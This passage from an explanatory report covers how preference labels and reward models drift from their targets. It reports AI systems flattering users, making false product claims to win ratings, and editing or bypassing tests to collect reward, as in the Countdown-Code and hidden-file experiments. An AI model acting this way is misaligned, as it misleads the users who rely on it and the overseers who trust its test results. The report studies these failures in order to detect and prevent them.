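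They then gave the full passages to both the policy and the reward model, switched to a newer language model that could handle the extra text, and had it reason before answering. Training against LMArena votes now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from restoring the text.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so their results don't show whether people would still approve more of the wrong answers after the corrected training. They also didn't retrain the programming model, though they found that roughly a third of its problem descriptions were cut short and that its programs had a tight length limit. That limit may itself have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They accept that training on human approval can reward misleading answers, but they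 question how often this happens in a realistic set-up, which the 2024 experiment can no longer settle.

The evaluators' errors before RLHF are harder to dismiss. People with the passage in front of them misjudged more than 40% of the answers, when guessing would have produced a 50% error rate. The students misjudged 31% of the programs. Answers from a model that had read the whole passage might be easier or harder to judge, but a developer who collects labels under similar time limits should expect those labels to predict correctness only weakly.

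### Foresight and hindsight

Most requests for advice have no answer key. Users usually rate advice before acting on it, so the rating is a surrogate outcome, like the suppressed heartbeats in the heart-drug trial. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this a judgement from foresight, because it depends on how the user expects things to turn out. A hindsight rating comes after the user has learnt the result. The difference is especially important for chatbots because they supply much of the information behind the user's expectations.

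Their main experiment is a shopping task. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can choose one of three products or buy nothing. The chatbot can see a table of the products' features and the customer can't. The researchers score the result as follows:

- Buying nothing: utility = 0
- Buying a product without the required feature: utility = −1
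- Buying a suitable product: utility = lowest price of any suitable product / price paid

If the cheapest 8K television costs $1,000, buying it scores 1. Buying another 8K model for $1,250 scores 0.8, and buying a $700 set without 8K scores −1.

Now suppose that none of the three televisions has 8K. If the chatbot admits this, the customer buys nothing and scores 0. If it falsely says that the cheapest one does, the customer may be 95% sure of having found the right television and expect a utility of

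0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90

The real utility is −1. A rating given now favours the false claim, but one given after the television arrives would favour the honest answer.

Training used simulated customers instead of real ones. The language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, chose a product, supplied the outcome and picked the better of two conversations. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons to train smaller models as chatbots. When the simulated customer gave feedback immediately, its satisfaction rose throughout training while utility fell below zero. When the customer learnt whether the purchase had the required feature before giving feedback, satisfaction and utility rose together. Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility when the chatbot recommended restaurants or online courses.

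A simulated outcome may be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that such mistakes don't reward the chatbot for deceiving users, provided that the simulator doesn't see the conversation. The chatbot then can't raise its rating by changing the simulator's estimate of the product. But if the simulator systematically overrated one brand, a chatbot trained on its outcomes could learn to recommend that brand.

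The researchers also tested two of the trained chatbots with 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, asked about the products and got replies that the chatbot had generated in advance. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether their product met the requirement and chose whether to keep the product, and everyone rated the service again.

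| Chatbot's training | Immediate rating | Hindsight rating | Utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly equal immediate ratings, with the one that gave worse advice slightly ahead. People who gave higher immediate ratings to the chatbot trained with hindsight tended to have made better purchases, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the other chatbot. A developer who checked ratings against outcomes on an honest model could therefore conclude that ratings are a good label, train on them, and end up with a model whose ratings are no longer a reliable guide to outcomes.

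The participants were real people with hypothetical needs and purchases, so none of them had to use a television that didn't suit them. The task is also unusually easy to score because a table records whether each product is suitable. No such table exists for career advice, and good advice can turn out badly through bad luck, which adds random error to hindsight ratings.

### Ratings on Claude.ai

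People who rate a public chatbot's responses bring real problems to it, but the developer rarely learns what happened afterwards. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude.ai had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. A language model classified each conversation by whether it risked distorting the user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. It also checked for signs that this had already happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

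The table compares the share of thumbs-up ratings in these conversations with the average for all rated conversations.

| What the conversation may distort | Example | Moderate or severe risk | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The chatbot confirms that strangers are spying on the user | Above average | Above average |
| Moral judgements | The chatbot declares the user's partner toxic, and the user accepts this | Above average | Well below average |
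| Actions | The chatbot writes a message to a partner, and the user sends it unchanged | Above average | Well below average |

Users therefore tended to approve of all three kinds of risky conversation. Where harm seems to have occurred, their ratings depended on whether they noticed it. The researchers often identified distorted actions and judgements from expressions of regret, so the low ratings for those conversations partly follow from how the category was defined. Users with distorted beliefs mostly kept them. Some ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators and still approved of the conversation.

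Such cases were rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, 0.076% carried a severe risk of distorting beliefs, and 0.048% showed signs that a distortion had occurred. The second figure is probably too low, since a user who acts on bad advice may never come back to mention it.

These are also correlations among people who chose to leave a rating. Someone who wanted agreement and got it may be unusually likely to leave one, and the data can't show how the same person would have rated a more cautious answer. The researchers checked whether the topic of the conversation explained the pattern and found similar results across topics.

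Sharma and colleagues also suggest that people may want to defer. Adults often hand decisions to someone else, and a user who asks for a finished message may be glad not to write it. If so, the thumbs-up correctly records what the user wanted, but it would still be a poor label if the target were advice that users endorse on reflection. Asking users again a month later would help distinguish those who were content to defer from those who just went along with the advice, because the first group should still be content and the second may not be.

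Few studies follow users long enough to measure later outcomes. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes about topics such as health, careers or relationships and later reported following its advice. Sharma and colleagues cite it as one of two randomised trials in which sustained use of AI had no discernible long-term benefit for well-being. Following advice is therefore also weak evidence that the advice helped.

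### Whether the reward model shares the preference

A reward model may not have the same faults as thumbs data, because developers can train it on other labels as well. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite risky answers, such as requests for the chatbot to make a moral judgement for the user, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated 32 answers to each. From increasingly large sets of these answers, the researchers picked the one the reward model scored highest. If the model tended to score risky answers higher, the share of risky answers among those picked should have risen with the size of the set.

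The share hardly changed in either direction. The reward model did not show the clear preference for risky answers that the users' ratings suggest, but it did little to discourage them either. For comparison, the researchers simulated one reward model that always chose risky answers when it could and another that always avoided them.

The test used artificial prompts, and the language model that judged whether answers were risky was inconsistent. It sometimes gave different verdicts on two answers with the same advice because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". Given these weaknesses, the result is better evidence that this reward model fails to discourage risky answers than that it is neutral about them.

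### Experiments with sycophantic advice

An experiment can supply the comparison that the Claude.ai data lack. Across three experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues randomly assigned 2,405 participants to receive advice that either endorsed or criticised their conduct in a dispute (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026).

In the first two studies, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that the poster was. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The table shows how sycophantic advice affected ratings on a 1-to-7 scale.

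| Experiment | Quality of the advice | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the tone of the advice | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, varying its stated source | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

People gave higher ratings to the advice that made them less willing to apologise or put things right. Preference labels collected at the end of any of these experiments would on average have favoured the sycophantic answer. Earlier analyses had found the same tendency in existing preference datasets, but these experiments also measured how the advice affected the people who preferred it.

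In the second experiment, an AI wrote all the advice, but some participants were told that it came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those who thought it came from an AI rated it lower and trusted it less, but it changed their judgement of the dispute just as much. Distrust was therefore not enough to protect them from its influence. A lower rating can reflect an opinion of the source and be a poor measure of the advice's effect.

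Willingness to repair a relationship is also a limited reference measure. Cheng and colleagues asked about it straight after the advice, so it is an early outcome too, and they did not check whether participants later apologised. The messages participants wrote to the other person in the dispute provide some evidence beyond the rating scale. In these messages, 75% of those who had received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice.

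In the live chats, no outside judge decided who had been at fault, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined disputes avoid this problem to the extent that the Reddit vote was fair. Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral condition, so the gap between the groups combines the effect of endorsement with the effect of criticism. Part of the difference in quality ratings may come from people marking down a chatbot for criticising them.

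### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It also describes how several checks OpenAI ran before the release failed.

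OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and gave no figures for the effect of each change, so it's unclear how much of the problem came from the ratings.

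Three kinds of evidence bore on the decision to release:

| Check | Result | What it could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test sets | Generally good | The abilities and behaviour they covered, which did not include sycophancy |
| A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new model | Users seemed to like it | Changes in thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use |
| Expert testers who talked to the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off | Departures from how the testers thought the model should behave |

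Users probably did like the new model, as the A/B test indicated. But the developers had trained it partly on users' approval, so we would expect approval to rise whether or not the answers had improved. Suppose an update makes advice less useful, which lowers the thumbs-up rate by two percentage points, and also more flattering, which raises it by six. The reward based on thumbs ratings goes up and the A/B test shows a gain of four points, but neither shows that the advice has become worse.

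The expert testers were the only group whose judgement did not depend on whether users were pleased. They were experienced and knew OpenAI's written principles for the model's behaviour, which discourage sycophancy. But their warning was vague. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and nobody had listed sycophancy as something to test for. OpenAI had to weigh a few people's unease against good test results and positive user data, and it chose to release the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

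Sorting the evidence by source makes the choice look easier. The user data largely repeated what the reward had already measured, so they added little independent support. The test sets were independent but did not cover the problem. The only evidence about the problem was therefore the testers' unease, which was unfavourable.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. A sycophancy test will catch a repeat of this failure, but testers remain the better safeguard against flaws that nobody has identified yet.

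In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI also proposed a different label. It blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help where users come to regret following advice, as the buyers in the shopping study did when they learnt what they had bought. It would help much less with the Claude.ai users who adopted false beliefs, because many of them remained satisfied.

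A reference measure for those cases has to come from someone whose opinion the chatbot has not influenced. A fact-checker could check the claim that strangers are spying on the user, and a counsellor who has heard both sides of a quarrel could judge the advice about it. Either can be wrong, but a chatbot can't get a more favourable verdict from them by flattering the user.

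## Optimising the label and watching the target

Most of the checks described so far compare a label with its target on existing cases. But training favours responses that score highly, and the original data may have contained few like them. The heart-drug trial revealed the drugs' harm because researchers changed the surrogate and then counted deaths. Developers can test a reward in the same way, by deliberately raising it and measuring whether the target also rises.

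### Why a good proxy can fail

Suppose a chatbot's responses to a prompt vary evenly in quality from 0 to 1. For 99 responses in 100, the reward model's score equals the quality. The other response is worthless, perhaps because it makes a convincing false claim, but it scores between 1 and 2. This reward model looks excellent on ordinary responses, because it picks the better of two about 98% of the time and its scores correlate with quality at 0.87.

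The developer now uses best-of-n selection, which means generating n responses and keeping the one with the highest score.

| n | KL | Average score | Average quality | Worthless responses among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.03 | 0.80 | 15% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.25 | 0.52 | 47% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 1.64 | 0.08 | 92% |

The score rises all the way down the table, while quality peaks at around n = 10 and then collapses. The reward model is the same in every row, but as n increases, selection shifts towards responses that the model scores incorrectly.

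The KL column shows how far selection has moved the chatbot from its starting behaviour. If no two responses tie,

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

using natural logarithms. To derive this, let u be the share of ordinary responses that score below a given one. Ordinary responses have values of u spread evenly from 0 to 1, but the best of n has the density n × u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winners gives the formula. For n = 16 it is 2.773 − 0.9375, or about 1.84.

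Errors are easier to find among the responses that optimisation selects. In the example, an analyst would need to check about 1,000 ordinary responses to find ten of the worthless ones, but only about 21 winners of a best-of-64 selection. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar case and proposes collecting expert labels on outputs that an optimised model would favour, with extra weight on the less likely ones. In experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, correcting an LLM judge with these labels reduced the exploitation of its errors, while using labels on the starting model's outputs did not.

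### Running the test

An optimisation test has four steps:

1. Choose a reference measure that played no part in training the reward model.
2. Choose a way to vary the pressure, such as n, the number of training steps or the strength of the KL penalty.
3. At each level, sample some responses and record both the score and the reference measure.
4. Find the level at which the reference measure stops rising while the score continues to climb.

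Best-of-n is the easiest place to start because it requires no training, and one large pool of responses can supply the estimates for every smaller n. But a label that passes at n = 64 may still fail in a long reinforcement learning run, because training changes the policy step by step and can reach responses that the starting model would almost never write.

### The 2022 experiments

Tracking a reference measure through many levels of optimisation pressure is expensive if people have to supply it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels, optimised against those smaller models,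 and scored the results with the gold model.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' own scores kept increasing. With d for the square root of KL, two formulas fitted the gold score's gain:

- Best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)
- Reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. In the first formula, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL is four times as large. In the second, the gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000.

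Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their gold scores peaked higher. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size learnt almost nothing. Reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL that is safe for one method is not safe for the other. A KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

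They also worked out what random error alone would do. If the score equals quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, then

share of a gain in score that is real = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

When quality and the label's error have equal variances, half of every gain in the label's score is real, and quality never falls. A falling gold score therefore points to errors of another kind, or to noise with more extreme values. Researchers attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data.

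The gold model supplied both the labels and the final scores, so the labels had no systematic error. The experiment measured only the error that a reward model adds when it learns from correct labels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

### What later work has changed

The reference measure also rises and then falls when there is no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found this pattern in methods that train a policy directly on preference labels. Its reference measure was GPT-4's judgements. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

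*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern when the reward came from a list of grading criteria. On medical questions, the reward kept rising to 72%, but a held-out measure peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and had declined by step 600. In a similar run on science questions, the held-out measure fell 22 points from its peak.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clear rule for how the amount of preference data affects the peak gold score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data raised it by less than the one before. The exact formula is uncertain, because the plain logarithm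 fitted almost as well. For the smallest reward model, its R² was 0.990, against 0.992 for the square root of the logarithm. Linear growth fitted far worse, at 0.571.

The theory also implies that the KL a developer allows should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data would justify about 2.3 more units of KL. The theory does not give a starting figure, because that depends on how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others, which is hard to measure. The general pattern held when random noise flipped 33.6% of the labels, but the study did not test human preferences or train a policy.

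A common remedy is to collect new labels on the trained policy's responses and retrain the reward model. Under some simplifying assumptions, the 2022 formula implies that dividing the same distance d into k rounds adds b × d × log k to the final gold score. But the same annotators will bring the same habits to the new labels. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other's blind spots instead of removing them.

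Human ratings can also predict the beginning of the curve before any optimisation. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, collect several ratings per item and estimate two numbers:

gain in quality ≈ A × √KL + B × KL

A grows with the correlation between score and quality. B depends largely on how good the items with extreme scores are, so two proxies with the same correlation can produce different curves. On held-out items, using both numbers predicted the gain better than using A alone. However, the researchers checked the forecast only up to a KL of 0.10, and choosing the higher-scoring of two responses already gives a KL of 0.19. The method can therefore compare proxies under light optimisation, but it can't find where quality peaks if the peak is at a much higher KL.

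### An early warning from covariance

An analyst who is worried about a particular behaviour can predict whether training will increase it. The analysis of sycophancy by Shapira and colleagues starts from the formula for the trained policy given in the opening section, which multiplies each response's probability by e^(β × reward). When β, the optimisation pressure, is small, this multiplier is close to 1 + β × reward. On a given prompt, the behaviour's frequency then changes by about

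β × covariance(behaviour, reward)

where the covariance is over the starting model's responses. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the covariance equals p × (1 − p) × gap. Here p is the share of responses that show the behaviour, and the gap is how much more reward they earn on average.

Suppose 10% of responses flatter the user, and they earn 0.5 more reward than the rest. At β = 1, the approximation predicts a rise of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points. If the reward is constant within each group, the exact new share is

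0.1 × e^0.5 / (0.1 × e^0.5 + 0.9) = 15.5%

which is a rise of 5.5 points. At β = 4, the approximation gives 18 points and the exact answer is 35, so it is a guide to the direction of early change more than to the final amount.

Stronger training pressure can even reverse the direction in which a behaviour changes. Suppose half the responses correct the user's mistake and score 0.5. The other half agree with the user, and of those, 90% score 0 and 10% score 4. Agreement averages 0.4, so gentle training makes it slightly rarer. But at β = 1, the few very high scores dominate and agreement rises to 79%.

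Shapira and colleagues measured the gap on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-n selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts as n grew, and less common on the others. The check doesn't require people to rate each response, but analysts have to specify the behaviour and be able to recognise it reliably.

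Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested the same idea in 54 training runs. They made eight versions of a reward model that rewarded features such as headings and lists more or less than the original did. Before training, they used the covariance between each feature and the change in reward to forecast how the policy would respond. Two versions made response length go out of control, and the researchers excluded them under a rule set in advance. For the other six, the forecasts gave a consistent direction for 20 changes in behaviour, and all 20 directions were correct after 200 training steps. The forecasts accounted for 82% of the change in headings, lists and length.

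Predicting harm was harder. The researchers also used the covariance to rank the edited reward models by how far the reward would diverge from the scores of two stronger reward models. The predicted ranking was nearly right over the first 30 steps, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but it had reversed by step 200. By then, the policy had moved away from the responses used to calculate the covariance. Developers who use the covariance as a warning should therefore recalculate it during training.

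### When passing the tests is the label

For programming and mathematics, developers often replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer. This removes the influence of annotators' habits, but passing the tests is still a proxy for solving the problem. Measuring the gap between the two usually takes a lot of work, since someone has to read the code.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task in which true success is easy to compute. The model must combine some given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can reach 26 from 3, 5 and 7 with 3 × 7 + 5. The model can edit both the file that holds the problem and the file that tests the solution. The reward is 1 if the test passes. A separate program, not used in training, checks the answer against the original problem. Passing the test with a wrong answer counts as reward hacking, which means raising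 a reward without achieving what it stands for.

Most developers first train a model on worked examples, so the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini write about 16,000 and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these passed by cheating, for instance by making the test always return "True". The test was still an almost perfect proxy on this data, because nearly 99% of the passing solutions were correct.

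Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learnt to cheat. The researchers then trained the other six on the worked examples before reinforcement learning. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated on 96% of problems in the final evaluation, and its rate of correct answers fell as its reward rose. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated even after seeing the same examples.

The habit also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a standard programming test, the researchers showed the models some of the test cases and hid the rest. Among the same Qwen model's solutions that passed the visible cases, the share that cheated, for example by copying the expected outputs into the code, rose from 3% to 38%. A language model judged which solutions cheated, and its agreement with human annotators was moderate to substantial.

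Removing the cheating examples before training kept cheating near zero and gave the highest rate of correct answers. This requires checking the true result once for each example. A penalty during training also helped, and requires only a program that detects when the model edits the wrong file. Telling the model not to tamper with the tests reduced cheating but made the model much worse at solving the problems.

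In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in 21 text games, such as a hidden file with the solution, so that a program could record whenever a model used one. Across 12 models from several companies, the average hacking rate was 17%. Some of this may be curiosity, because opening the hidden file counts as hacking even if the model doesn't use the solution. In a separate experiment with five models, hacking generally became more common as the games got harder. A developer who checks a reward only on easy problems may therefore underestimate how often a model will exploit it.

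### What a correlation guarantees

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy by its correlation with the target on the cases that a starting policy produces. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the target worse than it was under that policy. In one example, a few self-driving cars help to regulate the flow of simulated traffic. With ordinary driving, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys, but a policy trained to maximise speed made journeys longer. The correlation between proxy and target also broke down under optimisation in simulations of pandemic control and blood sugar management, and in RLHF.

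A correlation does give some protection if the policy stays close to where it started. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a lower limit on the improvement in the target:

improvement ≥ r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)

G is the gain in the average proxy score, and both gains are in standard deviations under the starting policy. The term χ² (chi-squared) is another measure of distance between distributions. For best-of-n selection without ties it equals (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). Applied to the reward model at the start of this section, where r is 0.87, the limit compares with the real change in quality as follows:

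| n | Guaranteed improvement | Real improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 0.44 | 1.05 |
| 64 | −0.35 | 0.08 |
| 256 | −2.01 | −1.44 |

The guarantee stops applying somewhere between n = 16 and n = 64, before quality drops below its starting level. Over that range, KL rises only from 1.8 to 3.2, while χ² rises from 7 to 31. This is one reason to penalise χ² instead of KL, as Laidlaw and colleagues recommend. In their experiments, the χ² penalty often gave better results on the target, and its strength needed less precise tuning.

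To use the guarantee, an analyst has to know r, and an estimate from a sample can be badly wrong. A sample of 100 ordinary responses has a 37% chance of containing none of the worthless ones. A sample without them would have a correlation of 1, and the formula would then imply that quality rises in step with the score indefinitely. A correlation also places no limit on how bad a response can be if the starting policy never produces it.

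### Detectors that use no reference measure

All these tests are easier if a developer can recognise reward hacking from the policy itself. One approach has a language model read the policy's written reasoning and look for signs of cheating. Another, called TRACE, cuts the reasoning short and checks whether the policy can already give the rewarded answer. If it can, it probably did not need the rest of the reasoning.

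*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) instead examines how the model's parameters would have to change to make a given piece of reasoning more likely. The method compresses these changes into a short list of numbers for each response and sorts the responses into two clusters. An expert then inspects 16 responses from each cluster to decide which cluster contains the hacking. In the experiments, a strong language model took the expert's role.

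They tested the method on mathematics, programming and logic problems with known loopholes, such as a correct answer hidden in the problem's ID number. On the programming problems, its F1 score was around 80%, compared with about 60% for TRACE and about 10% for reading the reasoning. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hacking that is caught.

The method assumes that hacking and honest work leave different traces and that both are present. Its accuracy dropped once more than 90% of responses were hacking, because the clustering tends to produce groups of similar size. The researchers also needed true labels to test the method. For mathematics and programming, they got these by replacing the hidden answer with a wrong one and checking whether the model still solved the problem.

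*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that a policy's internal activations differ between over-optimised and normal responses. Its illustration compares eight responses of each kind, which someone first had to classify as over-optimised or normal.

These detectors are best suited to loopholes that let a model skip the work, because skipping it may leave a trace. Errors in preference labels can be harder to catch this way. A policy trained on the judgements of people who like flattery may flatter users in nearly every response, leaving no cluster of honest responses to compare them with. An expert who shares the annotators' taste could also inspect these responses and find nothing wrong.

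## Choosing methods for large sets of preference labels

A developer may have hundreds of thousands of preference labels but only enough money for experts to check a few hundred. The best way to spend that money depends on why the labels are hard to check.

### Three meanings of scale

A dataset can grow in size while the labeling task stays the same. A team that could once read all 500 of its comparisons may now have 500,000. Automated methods still work, and the extra data help them find smaller patterns. But a labeling habit that spoils 8% of the labels now affects 40,000 comparisons instead of 40.

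Scaling up can also mean labelling harder tasks. Someone who can compare two recipes may be unable to compare two long programs or two summaries of research on a drug. More labels from that person give a more precise estimate of which answer looks better. To learn which answer is better, the team needs experts, more time per pair or a check that doesn't rely on judgement, such as running the program.

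A developer may want labels for a target that nobody has defined precisely, such as helpfulness. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that preference labels work well when annotators agree on what they are judging, already have stable views about it and can express those views through the interface. Many comparisons between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one probably meet these conditions, but judgements of political neutrality or emotional support often don't. A team can't choose a reference measure for helpfulness until it decides, for example, whether a comforting but vague answer should rank above an informative but cold one.

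One dataset can have all three problems, so it makes sense to sort the prompts before choosing a method. Analysts can run automated tests on programs and send medical questions to doctors. Requests for comfort may need clearer instructions before anyone labels them.

### What each method can find

The costs in this table are rough ratings of what it takes to establish one real problem with the labels, including any follow-up.

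| Method | Outside information needed | Cost per finding | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression or feature discovery on existing labels | None to find a pattern, but a trusted judgement to call it an error | Low | Features that predict choices | Whether a feature causes the choice, and features that never differ within a pair |
| Repeated or reworded items | A second judgement from the same annotator | Low | Unstable opinions and careless work | Habits that an annotator applies consistently |
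| Comparing and interviewing annotators | Other annotators' labels and explanations | Medium | Different readings of the instructions | Misreadings that everyone shares |
| Counterfactual pairs | Edited answers and people's judgements of them | Medium | The effect of one feature | Features nobody thought to edit, and side effects of the editing |
| LLM judge on every pair | A sample of expert labels to test the judge | Low | Errors that the judge does not share | Biases common to the judge and the annotators |
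| Expert labels on a random sample | Experts with enough time | High | The average gap between label and target | Rare errors, and errors that experts also make |
| Correct answers | An answer key or a set of tests | Low once the key exists | Wrong answers that annotators approved | Qualities the key does not cover |
| Hindsight ratings and later outcomes | Contact with users after they act | High | Advice that pleased users and then failed | Harm that users never notice |
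| Optimisation test | A reference measure for the selected answers | Medium to high | Errors that are rare until training favours them | Harm that the reference measure does not cover |

Some of the leads from quick screens will be false. If a team tests 32 features, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect one or two false alarms even if the labels are perfect. Regression can also rank the leads wrongly. Kitch and Shah prove that a linear model can give the larger weight to the less important feature when people's preferences are not linear and some combinations of features are much more common than others.

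Screening annotators by background cannot replace repeated items as a check on their consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in how consistent annotators were.

### LLM judges as cheap reference measures

An LLM judge can provide a second opinion on every pair. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports spending about $4,000 on 100,000 GPT-4 judgements, or four cents each. But a judge is useful as a reference measure only if its errors differ from those in the labels.

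How well LLM judges agree with people depends on the task. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, note that LLM judges correlate strongly with people on general instructions, but question the judges' validity on tasks that require specialist knowledge. Agreement can also vary within a task. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and LLM judges, measured by a version of kappa, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects. In the earlier experiment with edited answers, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that LLM judges differed from people most on length and vagueness.

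Agreement between people and judges is misleading when they share a weakness. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites research in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both.

Adding more LLM judges helps less than one might expect. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models label sentence pairs that many people had already labeled. The panel's answers matched the spread of human opinion about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would have. The researchers estimate that a panel of similar judges, however large, would do no better than four people. Choosing less similar judges worked better. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the most accurate models with weaker but less similar ones made the errors more varied and slightly improved the panel's accuracy.

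Using several judges or reversing the order of answers does not correct biases the judges share, according to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026). In that paper, judges' ratings of how wordy a response was correlated at 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings.

A team can test a judge with edited answers before relying on it. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44 on a measure of preference for padded responses, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, a slight preference for the shorter version. The test also needs answers with useful content removed, because a judge that always chose the shorter response would pass a test on padding alone. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o penalized padding but still preferred complete answers to those missing useful content.

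Stronger models tend to be less biased. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured susceptibility to 12 biases and reported averages of 35.2% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have replaced both, so a team still has to test the judge it plans to use.

The examples in a judge's prompt can also affect its labels. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the worked examples shown to a judge that assessed answers to questions about videos. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate differed from the human consensus by 29.5 percentage points on one dataset and 19.5 on another. An equally strong skew towards rejection had no such effect. The paper recommends balancing the examples and averaging the results over at least four sets of them.

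Analysts can also use Kitch and Shah's method to compare how people and LLM judges weigh separate criteria. On reviews of scientific papers, GPT-4o came closer to human reviewers than Llama 3.1 70B did.

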